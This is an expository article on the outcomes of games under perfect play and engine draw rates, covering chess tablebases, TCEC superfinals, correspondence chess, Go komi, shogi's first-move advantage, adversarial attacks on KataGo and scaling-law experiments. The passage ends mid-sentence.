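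Results between strong players pointed to a draw in checkers and Othello, the two largest drawn games in the table, before either was solved. Van den Herik said that researchers expected checkers to be a draw because so many games at the highest level ended that way. Yamana reports that Othello players treated a draw as nearly certain before Takizawa's proof. Two cases are too few to establish a rule. In a game like Connect Four, where the win comes so late, strong players could draw many games before anyone found the winning line.

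### Chess endgame tablebases

Nobody has proved whether perfect play from the starting position of chess leads to a draw, but programs have solved endings with few pieces. An endgame tablebase records whether each position with a given set of pieces is a win, a loss or a draw. As in checkers, a program builds the table backward, starting from all the checkmates. It marks the positions in which the player to move can give mate, then those in which every move allows the opponent to do so, and repeats the process until it finds nothing new. The unmarked positions are draws. Captures and pawn promotions lead to positions in other tables, which the program must build first.

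Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases* calls the Lomonosov and Syzygy tablebases the two most comprehensive. Each covers all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first complete seven-piece set that is free to use. Eight-piece tablebases are only partly finished. Lichess' *Op1* announces a public collection of 63 tebibytes, computed with the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky, that covers many of the eight-piece positions likely to occur in real games. In these positions, a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file.

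Some wins in these tables take hundreds of moves. In one position with a queen and knight against a rook, bishop and knight, the stronger side needs 517 moves to force the first capture. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. This ending has no pawns, so a defender who finds good moves can claim a draw long before the first capture. Chess officials introduced the rule to stop players from continuing hopeless games indefinitely, but it also turns some theoretically won positions into draws. The Syzygy tables therefore distinguish five results: ordinary wins and losses, draws, and the wins and losses that the rule converts into draws.

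ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) remarks that "better" and "worse" lose their meaning in a tablebase, since each position is won, drawn or lost. The words still matter for players who make mistakes. A rook and bishop against a rook is usually a draw with perfect play, but the defence is difficult, and in master games the side with the bishop nearly always wins. The English grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won this ending in all 27 of his attempts.

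A program that plays only by a strong solution's table of values treats all draws as equal. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* reports that opponents find it surprisingly easy to draw against such a program. When the researchers graded drawn positions by how promising they were, the program won more often against both human players and a conventional engine.

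## Chess engines playing each other

Chess is too large for the methods that solved checkers, so the best evidence about its result under perfect play comes from games between engines. These games cannot prove that result, but they show what happens when very strong, nearly equal players meet, and how the outcome changes with the starting position.

### Draws from balanced openings

According to the Stockfish documentation, top engines of similar strength now draw close to 100% of their games from the starting position or any other balanced opening, especially with longer thinking times and powerful hardware. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading engine tournament, estimated that closely matched engines would draw nearly 90% of long games from such openings. Their estimate appears in an undated FAQ from the period when neural-network engines were new.

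In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Stefan Pohl, who runs an engine-testing website, had Stockfish 16 play 1,000 games against Torch 1, another top engine, with three minutes a side and an extra second per move. The engines drew 91.6% of the games from one set of balanced openings and 91.1% from a second set.

A small test by a hobbyist in November 2025 gave higher draw rates. Uski reported it in *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, a thread on a computer chess forum. Stockfish 17.1 played two 100-game matches against the development version, both without prepared openings. With 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds per move, 98% of the games were draws. With twice as much time, all of them were. The 100 draws are limited evidence, because if 3% of such games had a winner, about one 100-game match in 21 would still contain only draws.

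Uski's engines had a third of the thinking time of Pohl's in the faster match, yet they drew more often. They were newer and probably stronger, and the hardware may have been different. Unlike Stockfish and Torch, they were also two versions of the same program, so they probably judged most positions alike. Results between near-copies may therefore overstate how accurately the engines play.

### The drawing margin

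Engines can draw this often without always finding the best move, because a player can usually make several slightly inferior moves before a drawn position becomes lost. The drawing margin is how large the opponent's advantage can grow before the position is lost.

Stockfish's developers scale its evaluation so that 1.0 means a 50% chance of beating an equal opponent, based on games in which Stockfish played itself with 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds per move. At 0.0, nearly every game is a draw. At 1.0, the favoured side wins about half the games and draws nearly all the rest. With less time, or against a weaker opponent, the same evaluation leads to more wins.

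Around an evaluation of 1.0, engines therefore don't play well enough to settle whether the position is won. Their results there are mixed because the attacker sometimes misses a win and the defender sometimes misses a draw. As engines improve, the shift from draws to wins as the evaluation rises should become more abrupt. The Stockfish documentation predicts part of this change, that the draw rate at 0.0 will move closer to 100%.

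The starting position seems to lie well inside the drawing margin. TCEC's FAQ puts White's advantage there at 0.15 to 0.20, on an older scale that measured advantages in pawns. To keep most games from ending in draws, the organisers usually chose openings with an advantage of 0.40 to 0.65 on that scale for the second-highest league and 0.50 to 0.80 for the highest. White's initial advantage is at most half the smallest of these values.

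### Biased openings in the TCEC superfinals

Each TCEC season ends with a superfinal between the two best engines. According to Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*, the 2021 format was 100 games, with two hours per engine per game, plus ten seconds per move. The table shows some of the superfinals that Stockfish won, with results from Chessdom, the chess news site that runs the tournament. The latest season on Chessdom's list is Season 29, which ended in April 2026.

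| Season | Ended | Runner-up | Stockfish wins | Draws | Runner-up wins | Stockfish's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5 |
| 16 | October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 | 54.5 |
| 18 | July 2020 | Leela Chess Zero | 23 | 61 | 16 | 53.5 |
| 20 | February 2021 | Leela Chess Zero | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53 |
| 22 | April 2022 | KomodoDragon | 28 | 63 | 9 | 59.5 |
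| 24 | April 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 20 | 64 | 16 | 52 |
| 25 | October 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52 |
| 26 | June 2024 | Leela Chess Zero | 31 | 52 | 17 | 57 |
| 27 | January 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5 |
| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59 |

Draws fell from 81 to 36 in seven years while the engines became much stronger. The organisers were also choosing increasingly lopsided starting positions, which may explain why the trend seems to be the opposite of the one in balanced openings.

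The organizers had several reasons for using biased openings. Engines that choose their own opening moves tend to repeat themselves, and in one 100-game test, 88% of the games fell into just five of the categories used to classify openings. Audiences dislike long runs of draws. A match with few decisive games also leaves too much to luck. The FAQ describes a hypothetical superfinal with 95 draws, in which the champion wins three games and the runner-up two. Season 14 came fairly close to this, with Stockfish winning ten games to nine, the narrowest margin possible with 19 decisive games.

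The organisers therefore select 50 openings, most of which favour White, and the engines play each one twice, swapping colours. Jeroen Noomen, who chooses the superfinal openings, originally aimed for 65 to 80 draws in the 100 games, but has since chosen much more unbalanced openings. According to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025), he took lines from grandmaster games and Pohl's collection, and Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero analysed each candidate for seven to ten minutes on a very fast computer. Most of the chosen openings had evaluations between 0.90 and 1.10, which the article describes as "on the edge of a win and a draw", and two favoured Black.

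Results from individual seasons also suggest that the openings are the cause. Draws dropped to 61 in Season 18, for which Noomen had chosen more biased openings than usual, according to My TCEC Experience (2020), a blog that publishes tournament statistics. They rose again to 78 in Season 20. Noomen arranged the openings in that superfinal in order of increasing bias, as the grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero drew 60 of the first 70 games (86%) and won five each. In the last 30 games, they drew only 18 (60%), while Stockfish won nine and Leela won three.

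The TCEC Season 28 superfinal had fewer draws than the previous one, even though stronger engines and computers should have increased the number. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish improves noticeably every season and that the Season 28 hardware was far more powerful than before.

Pohl's test gives the clearest evidence, because he changed only the openings and kept the engines and thinking time the same. He took positions six or eight moves into games between strong human players, choosing those that another engine, KomodoDragon, evaluated as better for White. The table shows four of his sets, each with eight-move openings and 1,000 games.

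| White's advantage after the opening | Stockfish wins | Draws | Torch wins | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balanced | 64 | 916 | 20 | 52.2% |
| 0.85 to 0.94 | 347 | 537 | 116 | 61.5% |
| 0.95 to 1.04 | 415 | 426 | 159 | 62.8% |
| 1.05 to 1.14 | 430 | 329 | 241 | 59.5% |

Changing the opening reduced draws between the same two programs from 92% to 33%. The numbers in the first column are not directly comparable with Stockfish's scale because each engine measures advantages in its own way. Pohl notes that a newer version of KomodoDragon evaluates the same kind of position about 0.25 lower than an older one.

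### When both engines win the favoured side

Playing each opening twice, with the engines switching sides, helps to separate the effect of the position from that of the engine. If the opening is well inside the drawing margin, the engines draw both games and score one point each. They also score one point each if one side has a crushing advantage, because each engine wins with that side. One engine outscores the other most often when the opening is near the edge of the drawing margin, where the better engine may win with the favoured side and draw with the other.

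Two wins for the favoured side are therefore no evidence that either engine is better, because the starting position decided both games and neither engine defended better than the other. The wins also do not prove that the opening was lost, since both engines may have missed a difficult defence.

Nearly half of the decisive games in the Season 22 Superfinal cancelled out in this way. Stockfish won 28 games against KomodoDragon and lost nine, and Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points* reports that Stockfish did not lose a pair. Each time KomodoDragon won a game, Stockfish must therefore have won the other game of the pair with the same side of the opening. These nine pairs account for 18 of the 37 decisive games. Stockfish won the other 19, which produced the final margin.

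Season 26 was similar. My TCEC Experience (2024) describes two long stretches, 34 game pairs in all, in which Stockfish won 14 pairs, Leela Chess Zero won none, and 20 were level. Leela Chess Zero won 17 games in the match, but any game it won in those stretches was in an opening that Stockfish also won with the same side.

When openings are too biased, the favoured side wins both games in more pairs, and the better engine's lead shrinks. Pohl therefore recommends openings that produce draws in about 45% to 60% of games. In his test, Stockfish won 15 more games in the fourth row of the table than in the third, while Torch won 82 more. The effect was weaker in his other sets, where Stockfish's score stayed between 60% and 62% as draws fell from 57% to 35%, so it is uncertain exactly when bias becomes excessive.

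All of these biased sets show the gap between the engines much better than the balanced ones. Stockfish led Torch by 15 Elo points in the first row and 92 in the third. The programs were the same, but a slightly better move changes the result more often when the position is near the boundary between a draw and a win. Stockfish has also won twelve TCEC seasons in a row, most of them with openings of this kind. Near-equal engines may draw almost every game from balanced openings even when one would reliably beat the other from biased ones.

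### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players may use engines, databases and endgame tables, and they can take weeks over a move, far longer than any engine tournament allows. The Correspondence Chess League of America lists the results of the International Correspondence Chess Federation's world championship finals since 1950.

| Final | Years | White wins | Draws | Black wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
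| 1st | 1950–1953 | 43.5% | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 32.5% | 43.3% | 24.2% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 30.9% | 54.4% | 14.7% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 17.1% | 67.6% | 15.2% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 18.3% | 75.0% | 6.7% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 4.4% | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 5.1% | 87.5% | 7.4% |

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he says that he needed considerable luck and that one win came from an opponent's clerical error. The other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, often in satisfactory positions, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one of the drawn games.

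These forfeits explain why the draw rate appears to fall between the 30th and 32nd finals. The last-placed player lost 13 of his 16 games. At most four of the 120 games between the other players had a winner, so at least 96.7% were draws. The Spectator counts only one of these wins as ordinary. Forfeits and clerical errors are also mistakes, but they don't involve misjudging a chess position.

Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence final in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses, but Edwards says that strong correspondence events now regularly end without a single win. Edwards has also analysed his own older games with modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them.

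In the 33rd ICCF World Championship final, all 55 games finished by late November 2023 were draws. A month later there were nine wins, but they followed the death of one of the finalists, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. These counts come from *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum discussion started by Uski (2023). Another participant in the discussion described a qualifying event in which all games but one were drawn, leaving it unclear who should advance. The 33rd final ended in 2025 with ten players sharing the title.

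### Is chess a draw?

Strong players have long suspected that chess is a draw with perfect play. The Spectator quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, as writing that experts agreed on this. In his 1886 title match, 75% of the games had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches. This fall in decisive games as play improved is what one would expect if Steinitz was right.

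If White had a forced win that strong players could find, White would win a larger share of games as play became more accurate, as Ann did in the Nim example. In the correspondence finals, White's share instead fell from 43.5% to 4.4%, and Black's also fell. If either side has a forced win from the starting position, modern engines have not come close to finding it.

The remaining doubt is that two engines may overlook the same winning plan, in which case they will draw however many games they play, and giving them more time may not help. Edwards describes one of his games from before neural-network engines, in which the engines of the time preferred a line that won a pawn but led to an ending that was drawn because the defender could block the dark squares. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won. The engines could not search far enough ahead to tell the two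 endings apart. Modern engines judge such positions much better, but Edwards thinks long manoeuvres behind a fixed line of pawns may still give humans a chance.

Such a blind spot would also affect the evaluation scale, which the developers calibrated on the results of Stockfish's games against itself. If Stockfish always misses a winning plan, those games end in draws and the position's evaluation looks safe. White's small advantage at the start is therefore not independent evidence that the starting position is a draw. Correspondence results are not independent of engine results either, since one participant in the discussion of the 33rd final assumed that every player checks moves with Stockfish.

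Matches between programs of different designs reduce this worry. Stockfish uses a small, fast neural network and examines a very large number of positions, while Leela Chess Zero uses a large network and a different search method. They drew 60 of the first 70 games in the Season 20 superfinal, and each won five of the other ten. If there is a winning plan from the starting position, both kinds of program have missed it, as have every human player and every earlier engine. This could still happen if the win is long, like the one in Connect Four, and depends on a series of individually unremarkable moves.

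In his 2025 forum post, Uski declared that chess was solved. Another participant, Jef Kaan, accepted that engine matches alone could not establish this, but argued that the accumulated evidence amounted to an ultra-weak solution. He based this on Victor Allis's thesis, which defines such a solution as one where the value of the starting position "has been determined". A third, Peter Berger, agreed that chess is probably a draw but said nobody had come close to a serious attempt to solve it.

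Berger's reading is closer to how researchers have used the term, since Nash's result for Hex is a proof that covers every line of play. Thousands of drawn games show only that the players found no win in the lines they tried. These games make it very likely that chess is a draw with perfect play, and more draws between different kinds of engine would strengthen the case.

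## Go and shogi engines playing each other

When equally strong Go or shogi programs play each other, one of them usually wins, even though programs have long been stronger than the best humans at both games. Both games leave much less room for small mistakes than chess, in which engines can draw nearly every balanced game.

### Komi and the value of a Go game

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Black moves first, an advantage worth several points, so White receives extra points called komi. The usual komi is 6.5 points under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents a tied score.

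If Black would finish seven points ahead with perfect play and no komi, then perfect play would produce a Black win at any komi below seven, a White win at any komi above seven, and a draw at exactly seven. This may be the case on the 9×9 board. *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, which presents analysis by KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, puts Black seven points ahead under rules close to the Chinese ones.

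The scoring rules determine which differences in komi matter. Under Chinese rules, a player scores one point for each of her stones and each empty point they surround. A 19×19 board has 361 points, so the two scores normally add up to an odd number, which makes the margin between them odd too. According to the forum thread *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, komi of 5.5, 6 and 6.5 are therefore equivalent on such a board, while 6.5, 7 and 7.5 are all different.

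| Komi | Black leads by 5 before komi | Black leads by 7 | Black leads by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5, 6 or 6.5 | White wins | Black wins | Black wins |
| 7 | White wins | draw | Black wins |
| 7.5 | White wins | White wins | Black wins |

Japanese rules count surrounded points and captured stones but not the stones on the board. Black's score relative to White's is therefore either one point lower than under Chinese rules or the same, about equally often. In another thread, *What is the "Strong bot based fair komi" for 19x19*, a participant reported that KataGo rated a komi of 7 very close to fair under Chinese rules, and 6.5 slightly fairer than 6 under Japanese rules. A half-point komi cannot be fair between perfect players, since one side would win every game, but it can be fair between engines that cannot predict early in the game whether Black will lose the extra point. The same participant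 said that engines were very far from being able to predict this.

At the usual Chinese komi of 7.5, engines favour White. In *AI komi*, Fairbairn reported that his copy of Leela Zero, another strong program, gave White a 57.3% chance of winning from the empty board. A participant in *Fair komi without ties* recalled Julian Schrittwieser of DeepMind putting White's chances at about 55%. These are the programs' own estimates, not tournament results. Such programs learn to predict the winner of games they play against themselves, so the figures roughly indicate how often White would win if two copies played each other.

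If fair komi is 7, White would win every game between perfect players at a komi of 7.5, so White's win rate of 55% to 57% in engine games suggests that the engines still lose points. Games at this komi cannot be drawn, so losing a point or two can change the winner. The win rate therefore does not mean that these engines are worse at Go than chess engines are at chess.

The estimates of fair komi are also uncertain. *What about the komi discussion, now that KataGo is coming* records that an early version of KataGo put White 1.2 points ahead with a komi of 7.5, which implies a fair komi of 6.3, but put Black 9.1 points ahead with no komi. Even on the 7×7 board, where KataGo's developers have built a large collection of analysed positions, deeper search corrected several of the program's quick judgements, according to KataGo's notes on the collection.

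### Why shogi has few draws

Shogi resembles chess, and the aim is to capture the opposing king. The main difference is that a player who captures a piece may later return it to the board as her own. In chess, exchanges remove pieces for good, so a player who is slightly ahead may end up with too little left to force checkmate. In shogi, all 40 pieces stay available throughout the game and each capture gives a player a new piece to attack with, so a small advantage is more likely to grow into a win.

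A shogi game can still end without a winner, most often because the players keep repeating the same position. Under the ordinary rules, they then swap sides and play again instead of recording a draw.

Professional shogi players win about 52% to 53% of their official games when they move first. Among programs, the first-player winning rate was 83.9% in the final league of the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2026, according to an Asahi Shimbun report carried in Hiru News' *ai programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*. These rates correspond to a first-move advantage of about 14 to 21 Elo points for the professionals and nearly 290 for the programs.

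The report does not give the number of draws. Eight programs each played the other seven once, which makes 28 games, and 83.9% of 28 is 23.5. If the percentage counts a draw as half a win, as the league table did, between one and nine games were drawn and the second player won at most four.

A league of 28 games is a small sample, but other events show the same pattern. *将棋AIが強くなりすぎて、コンピュータ将棋大会は「ハンデ付きでも先手が勝率80％」に* (Morooka, 2026), a Japanese news report reposted by HeadTopics, gives first-player winning rates of about 80% to 90% for that championship and another 2026 event. First players also won about 80% of games in the main event of the seventh Denryū-sen, a computer shogi tournament, although the organisers had tried to offset their advantage. The first player started with three minutes on the clock and the second with ten, and if a position repeated, the second player received 0.6 of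 a win and the first player 0.4.

The organisers also had each pair of programs play twice, swapping sides. Two equal programs that win 80% of their games as first player would each win one of the two games about 68% of the time, assuming no draws and independent games. If they won 90% as first player, this would happen 82% of the time. As with heavily biased openings in chess, the position decides most games and only a few distinguish the programs.

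Morooka cites the shogi programmer Yaneurao, who says AI coding tools have recently helped many more teams build strong programs. As the gap between the leading programs narrowed, the advantage of moving first became more visible. The best programs reportedly no longer lose as first player unless their opening book, a set of moves prepared before the game, has a flaw. Tournament placings depend heavily on which programs find such flaws when moving second.

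The August 2026 issue of the Japan Shogi Association's magazine covered whether these results mean that shogi is a first-player win and whether the rules need to change, according to Mynavi News' *特集 先手勝率８割超えの衝撃！「棋士と将棋AI」 詳細は『将棋世界2026年8月号』にて* (2026). The trend is the opposite of the one in chess and is what one would expect from a first-player win, though nobody has proved the value of shogi under perfect play. However, the first player has more influence over which prepared opening the game follows, so some of the 80% win rate may reflect preparation that second players have not yet caught up with.

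### Training a program to beat KataGo

Go provides the clearest example of the blind spots that similar engines can share. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Like the chess engines, it combines search with a neural network, which suggests moves as well as evaluating positions. Its search is measured in visits per move, and more visits make it stronger.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to defeat KataGo. It started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo on any position but did not use its internal weights. They began with an early, weaker version of KataGo, moved to stronger versions once the attacker was winning often enough,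 and then let KataGo search more.

Their first attacker induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained a new attacker against that version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The table shows the new attacker's results against the original KataGo.

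| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

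The attacker is otherwise a poor player. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no set of Elo ratings can represent all four results.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it would not be expected to win any games against these programs.

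### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo using 4,096 visits.

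In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness. The table gives the results of the strongest ring attacks against each.

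| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. A new attacker trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any single, unchanging attack also took little compute, but the defences did not generalise. The successful attacks mostly used rings of a different size or shape, or with different stones inside them, and humans found these variations no harder to handle. The December 2023 version also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to another kind of attack. It needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

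Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and way of evaluating positions is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They suggest training against more varied opponents, which might reveal such weaknesses without a dedicated attacker.

### Even results and hidden errors

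KataGo was released in 2019, and many Go enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. Games between copies of KataGo could not have exposed the weaknesses either, since both copies shared them. A perfect player would score at least half the points against any opponent over both colours. KataGo's ordinary play was superhuman, but it scored less than 3% against the attacker at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability was close to the maximum.

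This weakens any conclusion about perfect play drawn from games between near-identical engines. Estimates of fair komi come from such games, although ring positions may be too rare in normal play to change them much. In shogi, second players find flaws in opening books, so even the leading programs' preparation contains mistakes. Chess engines may be less vulnerable, since programs with very different designs also draw with each other. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit.

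The only way to measure every error is to compare an engine's moves with a complete solution. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes how Romein and Bal did this for Awari, a seed-sowing game that is a draw under perfect play. Marvin and Softwari, two leading programs reputed to play almost perfectly, chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. Some of the errors may not have changed who won, but the programs' results against each other did not show how many errors they made.

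## Experiments that change the rules, the thinking time or the starting material

Engine tournaments bring new programs, faster computers and different openings each year. Some experiments instead keep the player the same and change one feature of the game, which shows more directly how much the outcome depends on the rules and what an advantage in time, computing power or material is worth.

### Nine changes to the rules of chess

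DeepMind's AlphaZero starts with only the rules of a game and learns by playing itself. Like KataGo, it combines search with a neural network. Because it needs no human games, researchers can train it on a game that hardly anyone has played. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained it from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine versions that each change one rule.

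Each trained program then played itself in 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. To stop it from repeating the same game, the researchers had it choose each side's first ten moves partly at random, favouring the moves its search had examined most.

| Version | Rule change | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | none | 51.8% | 50.8% |
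| No-castling | no castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No-castling (10) | no castling in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate=win | forcing stalemate wins | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Torpedo | pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Semi-torpedo | pawns may move two squares from their first two ranks | 53.6% | 50.9% |
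| Pawn-back | pawns may step backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Pawn-sideways | pawns may step sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Self-capture | players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% |

Draws became more common with the longer thinking time in all ten versions, and White's score moved closer to 50%. At both speeds, Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win had the lowest draw rates and gave White the largest advantage. Pawn one square and Pawn-back had the highest draw rates.

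The rule changes suggest why draw rates differ. In Torpedo, pawns promote sooner, and 28.7% of the fast games included a promotion by a two-square move. Without castling, getting the king to safety is harder. Counting stalemate as a win removes one of the losing side's main ways to save a game, while letting pawns step back helps defend weak squares. These changes may narrow or widen the drawing margin. They may also make the game harder, so the program makes more mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues favour the second explanation for some of the decisive versions, but draw rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

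The same opening can also have very different results under different rules. In a small set of Pawn-sideways chess games at one minute per move, White scored 100% against the Chigorin Defence, an unusual reply to White's queen's pawn. AlphaZero won these games through a lasting positional advantage rather than quick tactics. The King's Gambit, in which White offers a pawn on the second move, gave Black a large advantage in every version at one second per move. In preliminary tests with more time, most King's Gambit games ended in draws.

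These experiments do not prove what the result of perfect play would be in any version. If Torpedo were a win for White, White's score should eventually rise as play improved, but it fell. Tomašev and colleagues conclude only that the starting positions "might be theoretically drawn". In the slower games, White still won eight more Torpedo games per hundred than Black, and a sixtyfold increase in thinking time may be too small to reveal a long winning plan. AlphaZero was also playing a copy of itself, which would have missed the same plans. The researchers had no outside opponents to measure each program's strength against and assumed that all ten were about equally strong.

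It is also uncertain whether the differences would carry over to human players. In the first No-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner, but there was no matching event under ordinary rules to compare it with.

### Unequal thinking time

A second kind of experiment gives one copy of an engine more time than the other. The hobbyist behind rebel13.nl did this with Stockfish 14 and other engines, in tests last updated in October 2021. The copy with less time had about one second per move on a single processor core, and the games began from balanced openings. The Stockfish copy with more time scored 55.4% when it had twice as much, 59.9% with four times as much, 62.5% with eight times and 66.8% with sixteen times. The last score is a lead of about 120 Elo points.

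He also tested longer times, with two seconds against four, four against eight, and eight against sixteen. The table shows the Elo gain from each doubling for three engines of different strength.

| Engine and approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws at 1 against 2 | Draws at 8 against 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (3700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 84% | 89% |
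| Stockfish 11 (3500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 65% | 76% |
| Fruit 2.1 (2700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 39% | 44% |

The weakest engine in the table gained about as much from the last doubling of thinking time as from the first. Overall, the stronger engines gained less from each doubling and drew more of their games. Judging by the published game totals, Stockfish 14 played only 250 games at eight seconds against sixteen, so the apparent recovery in its gain from 15 points to 24 may be chance.

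Even a large advantage in thinking time was usually not enough to win. When one copy of Stockfish 14 had sixteen seconds per move and the other had two, 74.8% of the games were drawn. The copy with more time scored 61.4%, which implies that it won 24% of the games and lost only 1.2%.

Extra time may bring diminishing returns because Stockfish has few mistakes left to correct, in which case it is near perfect play. Or its remaining mistakes may come from its evaluation of positions, and a longer search with the same evaluation would repeat many of them. The hobbyist suspected that evaluation had become more important than search for the top engines. He also noted that some people in the 1990s had predicted that every game would be drawn once engines searched 14 half-moves ahead. In his tests, Stockfish 14 searched about twice that deep and still lost games.

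One second per move is very fast, so these figures don't show how much extra time helps in general. In Uski's 2025 matches, newer versions of Stockfish drew nearly every game at somewhat slower speeds. With so few decisive games, doubling the thinking time at tournament speeds would probably yield much less than 55.4%.

### How strength grows with computing power

Nobody has a perfect chess player to compare Stockfish with, so these matches cannot show how close it is to perfect play. Researchers can make that comparison in small games that programs have already solved.

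Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the size of the networks and the length of training, saved 2,800 versions during training, and had versions play each other in sets of 1,024 games, half with each colour. He then matched the best versions against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, and defined MoHex's rating as zero.

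On every board, strength followed an S-shaped curve as training compute increased. With very little compute, a network played no better than random. Above a threshold, its rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, then levelled off when the network reached perfect play. The best networks scored evenly with MoHex, which in Hex means that each program won when it moved first.

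On the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two-thirds of the games. Jones notes that the same figure comes from a simple model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. The player with twice the compute draws two-thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Jones thinks the agreement may be a coincidence.

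If two players both play perfectly, one with ten times the computing of the other still scores only 50% against it. The computing needed to reach perfect play depends heavily on the size of the game. In Hex, it rises sevenfold each time the board gains a row and a column. Jones's program needed just under three hours on one graphics card to reach perfect play on the nine-by-nine board. If the trend continued to nineteen by nineteen, the size of a Go board, the program would need about 280 million times as much computing. That is far beyond the boards he tested, but it shows why two very strong players may both remain far from perfect play in a large game.

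Jones also found that training and thinking time can partly replace each other. On the nine-by-nine board, a network with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and Pentago, with six repeats of each training run. They express the expected score of player i against player j, when each uses the best network size for its compute C, as:

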